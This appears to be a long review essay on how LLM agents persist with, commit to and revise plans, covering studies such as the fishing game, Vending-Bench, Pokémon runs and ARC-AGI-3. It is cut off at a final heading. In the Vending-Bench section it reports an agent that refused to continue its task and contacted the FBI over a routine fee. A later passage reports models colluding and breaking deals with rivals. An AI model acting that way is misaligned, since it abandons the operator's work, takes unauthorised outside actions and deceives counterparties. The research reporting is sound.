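*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) has language models play a fishing game adapted from an experiment with people. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind at a time, and scores a point for each full net. Each turn, the player is offered different amounts of each animal. A player who switches to a different kind before the net is full loses everything collected so far.

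Progress has value here, so carrying on is often right. Suppose a net holds 100 animals and already contains 40 crabs. If crabs now come five at a time, filling the net takes another 12 turns. A player offered 20 fish at a time could fill a new net in five turns, so giving up the 40 crabs is the better choice. Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0, and higher scores mean too much persistence.

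People averaged 3.17 and GPT-5 averaged 4.55. When GPT-5 finally switched, it chose the best alternative about as often as people did, but it filled fewer nets overall (36.7 compared with 38.6). Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.49) and Qwen3 32B (2.67) did not differ reliably from people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those, which was too seldom to calculate a score. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, switched too readily and scored −1.68. GPT-5 ran at minimum reasoning effort in the paper's main experiment, and apparently in this one too, so its result may not hold at higher reasoning effort.

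This looks like a sunk-cost effect, but the main experiment in the same paper suggests that Claude may simply tend to repeat its choices. Players chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover the recipe. They carried only knowledge from one attempt to the next, so they lost nothing by changing potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion on 93% of consecutive trials, although it got the recipe right only 7% of the time. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and succeeded on 40% of trials. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original web version with a moderate amount of reasoning and also tended to repeat goals and recipes whether or not they worked. The same tendency might lead these models to stick with a half-filled net.

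### Ten steps down a dead end

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment on the effect of work already done. The agents answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. One question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The answer was four documents away, through the curator's delegation and biography. A second trail led through the event's organising committee to a different person and company, and never reached the answer.

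Xiao and Yu filled the agent's history with up to ten searches along the dead-end trail, as if it had already made them. For comparison, other runs began with no history or with ten irrelevant searches of similar length. The agent then had 12 more tool calls. They counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

With no history, every model switched in every run. With the irrelevant history, only Qwen3-Next switched less often, in 87% of runs. After ten dead-end searches, its rate fell to 23.5%. Seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often than with the irrelevant history, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. A long context alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, which was modest for most of these models.

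Xiao and Yu also described the same ten searches either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. No model showed a reliable difference in persistence, and if anything, Qwen3-Next persisted more with the other assistant's work. Responsibility for the first decision mattered most in Staw's study, but it seems to have little effect on these agents.

Some of the apparent persistence could be obedience to the user, who told the agent after the invented history to continue its investigation from where it had left off. After a dead-end history, that reads like a request to pursue the same line of inquiry, but ten unrelated searches leave no single line to pursue.

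The results were less clear when agents did their own early searching and the search tool steered them towards the dead end. Many stopped before reaching a search that could have shown them the right trail. Of the 25 Qwen3-Next runs that reached such a search, 24 switched, but those may have been the runs in which the agent was already least likely to accept what it had found.

### Habit, past investment and a written plan

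At least three things could keep an agent on a course that no longer pays:

- Habit: it repeats an action because it has taken that action many times.
- Past investment: it continues because stopping would waste what it has already spent.
- A written plan: it continues because the text in front of it gives that as the next step.

Situated action research applies most directly to written plans, and none of these experiments included one. They therefore cannot confirm or refute a prediction about agents bound to their plans. They do show that an agent can be rigid without a plan, so rigid behaviour in an agent with a plan isn't enough to show that the plan caused it.

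Habit also matters for Agre and Chapman's alternative, in which an agent continually redecides what to do. Pengi's central circuit kept no record of earlier moves, so a run of successes could not make it favour one tactic. An LLM agent normally rereads its session before each action. In Ye's test, that text contained the evidence that a tool had stopped working, along with dozens of examples of the agent calling it anyway. Language models are good at continuing patterns in text, so an agent that pays close attention to its situation may copy its own past behaviour. This habit develops within a session, unlike the workflows that coding agents seem to learn in training. The agent in Ye's test still needs a record of earlier turns, because without one it could not know which group had worked last.

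Past investment has the weakest support of the three. When only the description of earlier spending changed, gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect and o4-mini showed almost none. Persistence was strong in the fishing game, but each extra crab added to the player's investment, repeated the same choice, and brought the player closer to a goal it had set at the start of the net. The results therefore don't show how much each of these influences contributed.

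The experiments also don't rule out that an agent simply decided early. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one interpretation near the start and follow it for the rest of the run. This could explain DeepSeek's tendency to stay with whichever group it tried first as well as habit does. Xiao and Yu found a strong effect of this kind when the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion cut the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points, largely because the agent searched for the suggested name and so found less evidence against it. It had no detectable effect on three of the Claude models. The agents had done no work when they received the suggestion, so neither habit nor past investment could have caused the error.

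Longer tasks mix all of these influences. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a simulated company in which Qwen3.5-397B formed an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the internal records. For two years it kept producing forecasts that supported the plan, and it put off raising money until the cash had almost run out. The agent's early belief, its plan, the two years of work based on that plan and its routine of making forecasts could each have kept it from changing course.

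## Long runs in games and a simulated business

During a long run, an agent sees far more than its context can hold, so it has to rely on goals and summaries it wrote earlier. These notes let it pursue a plan for days, but they can also preserve a mistake after the agent has lost the observations that would have exposed it.

### A goal that nobody could achieve

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes two complete runs. The first took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the scaffold. The second used a fixed scaffold and took 406.5 hours.

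The scaffold supplied much of the game's state as text because the model read the screen poorly. The model kept primary, secondary and tertiary goals, along with others such as contingency plans. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the model compressed its summaries again. A second copy of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns and tried to point out errors.

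In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in Blue. Gemini mixed up the versions and several times decided that it needed the Tea. It spent "many, many hours" looking for the item or trying to give it to the guard.

Further play could do little to correct this goal. The guard turns away anyone without a drink, so each refusal was consistent with the idea that he wanted Tea, and a failed search does not prove that an item doesn't exist. Google's report calls it "context poisoning" when false information spreads through the agent's goals and summaries, where it can take a very long time to undo. The second copy of Gemini read the same context as the first, so it was poorly placed to detect errors in it, and it sometimes caused such fixations itself.

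For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The model avoided several mistakes from the first run, though it may also have lost some useful knowledge. The second run took half as long, but it also used a later version of the model, so the instruction may not explain the difference.

Gemini's persistence also helped it succeed. After losing to one opponent, it spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon for a rematch, which it won. Later, a quirk of the scaffold trapped it on a slope, and it tried different escapes for four hours before it thought of flying out. Three hours in, those attempts would have looked as hopeless as the search for the Tea.

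Newer models need less help reading the screen. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the game. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports that Claude Fable 5 did so from screenshots. But FireRed is one of the remakes in which the guard does want Tea, so these wins don't show that the models would have avoided Gemini's mistake.

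### A delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a business with a single vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers to order products and instructs a sub-agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one) but can save notes elsewhere. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

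Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model failed in some runs, usually in the same way. The supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. That morning, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock them. The delivery often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error.

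Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and 1,076 messages. It went like this:

1. The agent believed that its orders had arrived, and its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misremembered the rules and thought that the run would end after ten days without sales.
2. At message 190, it searched for emergency contacts. Three messages later, it emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure.
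3. At message 245, it announced that it was closing the business.
4. At message 311, it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported the charge as unauthorised.
5. At message 359, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.
6. At message 391, after an automatic reminder to continue its mission, it refused because "The business is dead". It never resumed work.

By the agent's count at message 411, it had lost $24 and had $476 left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. It only had to wait for the email confirming delivery or check the inventory again later.

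The agent treated a scheduled event as one that had happened, much as PLANEX did with its robot's movements. The sub-agent reported errors, so the failure was not silent. The agent also gave up on selling anything within three weeks, so it did not stick to its plan for too long. But it kept its explanation of events and interpreted each new fact to fit. For example, it took a routine fee for theft because it believed it had closed the business.

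Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same mistake but recovered. It declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. Around message 1,081, it reread a delivery email. It had to compare two dates to see that the supplier had sent the email after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It then tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full context window caused these collapses. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context window had filled up, and across nine models the two dates were only weakly correlated (0.167). Nine averages are too few to rule out a link, but agents based on GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token context window than with a 30,000-token one.

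All of these models are now old, and the test has become harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. In a contest between competing vending machines, reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182. This suggests that Opus 5 seldom gave up in the third week, though the figure is not comparable with Sonnet's. An average can still hide a bad run, and *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. In the same contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, so an agent may not intend to follow a plan it announces to competitors.

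### Games without instructions

Gemini and the vending agents knew what they were trying to achieve. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player isn't told the goal, so it cannot start with a plan. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win, so it has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal. Later levels build on the rules of earlier ones.

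If a typical successful person finished a level in h actions and the agent took a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, with h/a capped at 1.15. An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes a fifteenth of the game's score.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get about that score by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and completing no other levels. The foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

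Scores then rose quickly. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures include 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra, from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
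| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The standard setup discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only its recent moves and the notes it chose to write. If the model worked out a plan but didn't write it down, it has to work it out again on the next move. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises old history instead of deleting it.

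When OpenAI made both changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup keeps the comparison between models fair. Both points seem right, but OpenAI's result matters more here because it shows that some of what looked like an inability to cope with unfamiliar games came from losing track of earlier plans and discoveries. Retaining old thoughts helped Sol, but it had kept Gemini looking for the Tea, so an agent also needs a way to tell which of its old thoughts are wrong.

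### Writing down the rules

On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on rules, positions and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to coloured mechanisms. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold that let it run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote four separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold around the same idea, in which the model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against the record of play, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the rules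 and the plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games this way, with Fable 5 replaying the games on which Opus 4.8 did poorly.

This is good evidence for the defenders of planning, whose remedy was a richer model of the world, closer monitoring and better replanning. An agent that predicts the whole screen, unlike PLANEX, can notice changes that don't affect its planned steps, so it is more likely to spot opportunities as well as obstacles.

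However, the games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are fixed, and nothing moves until the player does, whereas the bees Pengi faced moved on their own. A complete description of each game exists, and the agent only has to find it. Suchman argued that no such description exists for ordinary situations. ARC Prize concedes that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

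### Capability and surprise

The rise may not be due entirely to better handling of the unfamiliar. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, but in *DiG-bench* (2026) it cleared every level of five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games. The comparison is rough, because the imitations left out some of the spatial reasoning and the public games are relatively easy, but it suggests that the model had trouble with the grids as well as with unknown rules. Newer models may also have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used their colour code without being given it.

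Even so, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and an agent can hardly finish them in fewer moves than most people unless it learns new rules quickly. In small worlds with fixed rules and reliable feedback, the best agents of late 2026 have largely stopped failing when they encounter something unfamiliar.

That makes some of the evidence on faulty tools look dated. GPT-5.4, which submitted "aaabbbundefined" as an account number, scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3. The newest models might do much better in the faulty-tool tests too, but a high score in these games does not guarantee it, because the games never show the player a false screen. A corrupted tool result gives the agent false information from a source it normally trusts.

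Scores also don't show how an agent went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models with almost the same score, both under half a percent. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. In one game, it noticed that its moves produced mirror images, then went on to consider whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

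Success can be just as misleading. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

High scores on later levels show that newer agents can correct such theories or avoid them, but not how an agent uses a plan once its theory is right. It might write out twenty moves and execute them without checking the game between moves, or it might reconsider before each one. Since nothing in these games changes unless the player acts, both methods would produce the same moves and the same score.

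## How far ahead to commit and when to replan

Planning twenty moves ahead is riskier when an agent can see only part of its surroundings, because some moves are then based on guesses. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of relying on such guesses in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*.

They compared two policies. A conservative agent relies only on facts that it was given in the task or has observed. If those facts aren't enough to plan all the way to the goal, it plans to a nearer point, such as an unexplored room, and extends the plan when it gets there. An aggressive agent fills every gap with a guess, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. Like the bold and cautious agents of the Tileworld, these agents differ in how readily they reconsider a plan, but they also differ in how much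 of the plan is guesswork.

### Guessing through hidden rooms

In the first test world, Coin Collector, an agent must fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows where it is and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. If it tries to go through a wall, it gets an error message and stays where it is. In some runs, the aggressive agents also received ten statistics about the floor plans, for example that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. Huang and colleagues calculated these from the 100 test problems themselves, so the statistics were accurate.

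The other world was a simplified ALFWorld, with five rooms, 15 containers or pieces of furniture, and 15 objects. A typical task was to put a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet without knowing where either was. The agents received no statistics, but the objects were in realistic places, so common sense could help.

When the models wrote their plans directly as lists of actions, both policies solved at least 98% of the problems in both worlds. They differed in how often an action failed and how often the agent called the model. The table lists the number of failed attempts per problem in Coin Collector, followed by the number of model calls. The hybrid in the last column starts aggressive and turns conservative after a set number of failures.

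| Model | Conservative | Aggressive, no statistics | Aggressive, with statistics | Hybrid, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 / 4.23 | 3.10 / 4.09 | 1.47 / 2.47 | 1.01 / 2.71 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 / 4.43 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 1.51 / 2.51 | 1.09 / 2.90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 / 4.45 | 2.61 / 3.61 | 1.62 / 2.62 | 1.06 / 2.99 |

Without statistics, guessing saved only 3% to 19% of the model calls but caused about three failed attempts per problem. With statistics, the aggressive agents made about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones and failed about 1.5 times per problem. Common sense had a similar effect in the household world, where the aggressive agents made 33% fewer calls with DeepSeek and 38% fewer with Qwen, but again failed more often than the conservative ones.

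The 40% figure overstates what commitment alone achieves, because the conservative agents did not have access to the statistics. An agent that used them only to decide which door to try first might also have saved calls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such agents to future work.

Cautious planning also depends on keeping track of the facts. In other runs, the model described the world in PDDL and a conventional planning program worked out the actions. With DeepSeek as the model, the conservative version of this agent failed 1.59 times per problem in Coin Collector. Of those failures, 1.52 came from writing down the wrong current location, usually because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating the location.

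The aggressive agents sometimes went wrong without getting an error message. In 20% of their planning rounds in Coin Collector, a move succeeded but led to a different room from the one in the plan. The agent kept following the plan, and in nearly all of these rounds the environment rejected a later action. The agent could have caught the mistake sooner by comparing the room it was in with the room it expected. This is a small example of the second prediction, that a plan-bound agent is most vulnerable to surprises that trigger no check, although here the error usually became apparent soon afterwards.

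### Probabilities treated as facts

Huang and colleagues also looked at which unobserved connections the aggressive agents wrote into their PDDL files. The agents relied heavily on the statistics, especially the high percentages, and the researchers conclude that the agents treated probabilities almost as facts.

This is partly reasonable, because a basic PDDL file cannot express that a connection is 86% likely. The model has to include the connection or leave it out, and including it is the better guess. But the risk grows with the number of guesses. If a route depends on three independent connections that are each 85% likely, the whole route has only a 61% chance of existing. The finished plan does not mark which steps rest on guesses rather than observation.

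Gemini's behaviour is stronger evidence of a problem. When Gemini was given the statistics, the number of failed attempts that contradicted a known fact rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. It sometimes added back a likely connection after observing that the connection was absent. The experiment did not test inaccurate statistics, so it does not show how much harm they would do.

The hybrid agents can limit such harm. The hybrid in the table made about a third fewer failed attempts than the fully aggressive agent, but needed 0.2 to 0.4 more calls per problem. A designer can adjust how many failures make the agent turn conservative. In another version, the model chose whether to guess. When given statistics, it behaved much like the aggressive agent. Without them, DeepSeek and Qwen failed less than half as often as their aggressive versions, so these two models seem to have guessed less when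 they had less information. The hybrids were less reliable with PDDL, where DeepSeek's fixed version failed more often than either the purely aggressive or the purely conservative agent.

### A simple rule for the interval

How often an agent should replan depends on how much time and computation replanning takes, how often surprises occur, and how much harm they do before the agent notices. A short calculation, which does not come from any of the studies, illustrates how these factors combine.

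Suppose an agent replans every k steps and each replanning costs c, which comes to c/k per step. Surprises arrive at an average rate of r per step, and the agent notices them only when it replans. A surprise can fall anywhere in the interval, so on average it goes unnoticed for k/2 steps. If each of those stale steps costs w, surprises add rwk/2 per step:

cost per step = c/k + rwk/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The derivative with respect to k is −c/k² + rw/2, and setting it to zero gives the best interval:

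k = √(2c/(rw))

With c = 4 and w = 1, the agent should replan every 20 steps if a surprise arrives about once every 50 steps (a rate of 0.02), and every 5 steps if one arrives about once every three steps (a rate of 0.32). Surprises are 16 times as frequent in the second case, but the best interval is only a quarter as long. The interval doesn't have to be exact, because doubling or halving the best one raises the total cost by only 25%.

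The rule assumes that c, r and w are constant and known, that surprises arrive independently of what the agent does, and that every replanning repairs the plan. It also assumes that the harm from several surprises adds up. This last assumption matters little at the lower rate but a lot at the higher one, where an average of 1.6 surprises arrive in each five-step interval. If a stale plan instead adds a loss of 1 per step, however many surprises have hit it, the best interval at the lower rate is about 23 steps. At the higher rate, replanning is never worthwhile, because it adds a loss of 4 and the new plan lasts only about three steps before the next surprise.

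### Replanning on a schedule

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested fixed planning intervals in Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. Over 100 games, Llama 3.3 70B earned an average reward of 0.379 when it wrote a new plan every four steps, 0.349 when it planned at every step and 0.343 when it never planned. Planning at every step also used more than three times as much text as planning every four steps.

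The differences in reward are modest, but they suggest that replanning can hurt performance as well as use more computation. In a second task, the agent had to navigate a network of points while seeing only those nearby. The agent that planned at every step doubled back the most, apparently because each new plan could send it in a different direction. Agents that never planned also doubled back often. The best interval between plans varied with the model and the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network with little or no planning.

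All the agents in this comparison chose each action after reading the latest observation, and only the written plan stayed the same between updates. The result therefore shows that keeping a plan fixed for several steps can help an agent that still responds to its situation, not that an agent should execute four steps blindly. This fits Agre and Chapman's idea of a plan as one resource among others. The formula, however, assumes that the agent notices surprises only when it replans. An agent that can respond between updates loses less on each step taken under an outdated plan, so it can go longer before replanning.

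Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, found the opposite pattern. They trained a smaller Llama model to write a plan and revise it as it worked, then varied how often it revised the plan in BabyAI, a set of navigation and object-handling tasks in a grid world.

| Plan updated | Success | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.24% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.57% | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.28% | 24.5 |

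Training probably explains part of the difference. The model had learned to work with an update at every step, so longer intervals were unfamiliar to it. The plans also differed. Each line of a *PilotRL* plan recommends a single action, so the plan goes out of date as soon as one action has an unexpected result. The agents in Crafter wrote high-level plans, which Paglieri and colleagues argue stay useful for longer but give less guidance, although they did not test this separately. If they are right, high-level plans need less frequent replanning, and no single interval will suit every agent.

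### Letting the agent decide

An agent could replan only when it sees a reason to, instead of on a fixed schedule. Paglieri and colleagues tried instructions such as "plan only when necessary", but the models tended to plan either at every step or never. These were older models, and the instruction is vague. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro later followed a more concrete instruction to change tools after a failure, so a specific rule may work better than asking the model to judge when to replan.

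Training worked better than prompting. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on games that mixed planning steps with ordinary ones, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for doing well. Its average reward was 0.387, compared with 0.298 for a version trained in the same two stages without plans. With reinforcement learning alone, the model earned less when it could plan (0.210) than when it could not (0.274).

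Paglieri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge whether their agent's new plans were justified. It classified 41% as justified after reinforcement learning, up from 35% before. They present the justified plans as responses to changed circumstances, but by the criteria they gave the judge, a new plan also counted if the agent had completed the old one. The 41% figure therefore doesn't show how well the agent responds to surprises.

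### Replanning when an expectation fails

In the earlier notation, an agent that noticed every surprise at once and replanned only then would have a replanning overhead of rc per step. At the lower rate of surprises, this is 0.08, compared with 0.4 for the best fixed schedule. The trigger would therefore be worth using if checking for surprises added less than 0.32 per step. The difficulty is finding a reliable check with low overhead.

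Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built one for a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. The agent has to do something useful alongside a partner it has never met, who may switch from washing dishes to plating food without saying so. The check works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing, such as washing or chopping.
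2. After each of the partner's moves, it calculates how likely that behaviour would be if the partner were doing the job the agent currently thinks most probable.
3. If the behaviour is very unlikely, the agent has a possible contradiction.
4. It interrupts its own task only if it had been confident in its estimate, the estimate had been stable, and it had not replanned very recently.
5. The language model then chooses a new task using the updated probabilities.

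The researchers compared this trigger with replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finished a job or picked up a relevant item, and asking a separate language model whether to replan. The table shows average reward, with replans per episode in brackets, for two kitchen layouts and three groups of partners with different preferences.

| Kitchen and partners | Contradiction | Every 10 steps | Partner event | Model as judge |
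|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43.0) | 1,510 (169.0) | 1,480 (119.0) |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) | 304 (50.4) | 403 (34.0) |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51.0) | 1,370 (115.0) | 1,400 (98.0) |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (66.9) | 629 (107.1) | 721 (97.1) |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76.3) | 202 (87.5) | 201 (110.6) |
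| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (52.8) | 455 (110.9) | 558 (103.3) |

Waiting for a contradiction before replanning greatly reduces the number of replans, but it sometimes lowers reward. In the first row, two replans per episode did about as well as 43 to 169. Individual results varied by hundreds of points, so the differences in reward are too small to rank the methods. In the second row, replanning every ten steps earned considerably more than waiting for a contradiction. In a third layout, which forced the players to depend closely on each other, every method earned almost nothing.

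Identifying the change did not ensure that the agent responded to it. In the open kitchen, a comparison agent without the trigger identified its partner's job about as accurately as the agent with the trigger (78% of the time compared with 79%). But when its estimate was right, it chose or continued an unhelpful task in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the agent with the trigger. Using the probabilities only to interrupt the agent earned more than using them only in the prompt in seven of nine settings, although many of the differences were small.

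This bears on the old dispute about lists of conditions, because the agent doesn't need a list of everything that could go wrong. It checks whether the partner behaves as expected, so it can notice that something has changed before it knows what. But it still needs a hand-written list of jobs and a model of how a person doing each one would move. It also watches only the partner, so a broken stove would not count as a contradiction.

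### When replanning is too slow

An agent that replans on every trigger may fall behind events. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, studied this in simulated robots. Each request for a new plan includes a growing history of observations, failures and messages, so the model takes longer and longer to answer. In one navigation test, the robots completed every task, but 85.5% of their replanning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. The success rate doesn't measure these delays, which could be serious for a robot moving among people.

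In the formula, c rises during the task as the history grows. If c quadruples, the best interval doubles. Another solution is to shorten the history. With a module trained to remove the less useful parts, the share of missed deadlines in the navigation test fell to 4.7% with no loss of success.

Their controller also limits how often the robot can replan. The robot must wait a minimum number of steps between calls to the planner, and it must follow a new plan for a minimum number of steps before replacing it. Repeated failures can override both limits. On a harder set of manipulation tasks, the full system succeeded 80.0% of the time, while robots that never replanned and robots that replanned without a budget both failed. The full system also used the shorter history, so this result doesn't show how much the waiting rules contributed. A weakness of the rules is that a surprise that causes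 no failures won't override them, so the robot may have to follow a bad plan until the waiting period ends.

### What to do about a surprise

An agent should record what its plan assumes and mark each assumption as observed or guessed. The agent booking dinner might mark "the website accepted a table for six" as observed and "the website saved the right Friday" as guessed. None of these studies compared agents with and without such a list, so the case for it rests on failures it might prevent, such as Gemini-3-Flash restoring connections it had seen were absent. The list can also cause errors if the agent doesn't update it, as DeepSeek's outdated location shows, so the agent should replace each guess when a new observation settles it.

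Before acting, the agent should check the assumptions that its next few steps rely on. This advice has the best support. The contradiction trigger reduced mismatches between what the agent believed and what it did, and in the experiments with faulty tools, a general warning to examine results helped several models. The agent has less reason to reconsider the whole plan each time, since more frequent replanning did not reliably help in the kitchen and slightly hurt performance in Crafter. The dinner agent should look up the saved date before inviting anyone, but it doesn't need to reconsider the choice of restaurant.

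If an assumption turns out to be false, the agent should revise only the part of the plan that depended on it. No experiment here tests this directly. *PilotRL* keeps the completed steps and rewrites all the others, but Lu and colleagues did not compare this with smaller revisions. The indirect evidence is that agents doubled back more when they wrote a new plan at every step, and that revised household plans often broke constraints that earlier versions had met.

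An agent can also revise its plan too little. The coding agents with a mistaken test kept changing the patch when they needed to change the test. How much an agent revises should depend on which assumption failed. If the website saved the wrong Friday, the agent can correct the booking and keep the rest of the plan. If every suitable restaurant is full that evening, the agent needs to reconsider the date and everything it assumed about who could come.

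Finally, an agent should commit less where it cannot undo a mistake. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning for work such as automated laboratory procedures, but they have not tested it there. Their conservative agents made far fewer failed moves in Coin Collector, though a failed move in that game does no damage. The interval formula only partly supports the advice. It calls for more frequent replanning when each stale step does more harm, but an irreversible action can still fall just before the next scheduled check. It is safer to check right before any such action. The dinner agent can search for and compare restaurants using guesses, because a wasted search does little harm, and then confirm the date, time and number of guests immediately before it sends the invitations.

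## How to test for over-commitment to a coarse plan

The dinner agent could confirm every detail before sending its invitations and still have spent an hour on a plan it should have dropped. The usual measures would not reveal this. Success rates don't measure how long the agent ignored an easier way to arrange the dinner, and compliance metrics don't measure whether the plan it followed was still a good one. Counting replans doesn't help either, because an agent can rewrite its plan ten times and keep the one wrong assumption.

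Failures are just as ambiguous. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, notes that a low score does not show whether the agent lacked a fact, had it but did not use it, or stalled later. In one case, an agent wrongly recorded a rejection as a requirement to wait for another record, and was still waiting days later.

### Three criteria

To show that an agent over-committed in a particular run, a test has to establish three things:

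1. At some point, continuing with the plan became worse than an alternative open to the agent, even allowing for the effort of switching.
2. The agent had evidence of this.
3. The agent continued with the plan anyway.

The allowance for effort follows Bratman and colleagues' example of the repair robot. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* similarly uses the term "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents a useful revision.

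Testers need to decide whether an agent has evidence against its plan only when that evidence is in its context, which is the stricter standard, or also when one easy check would reveal it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that most failures came from impossible actions that a query about the current state would have exposed. The paper compares these agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which did not stop to reconsider. But an agent that never looked is different from one that saw the evidence and carried on, so a test should count the two separately.

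*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) comes close to meeting all three criteria. It describes 30 runs in which an agent inherited a plan and the requirement behind the plan changed. The agent had an outdated copy of the requirement in only three runs. In 15 runs, it had the new requirement but still took the wrong action from the old plan. This doesn't prove the plan caused the error, because an agent with no plan might also have overlooked the change.

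### Copying a run

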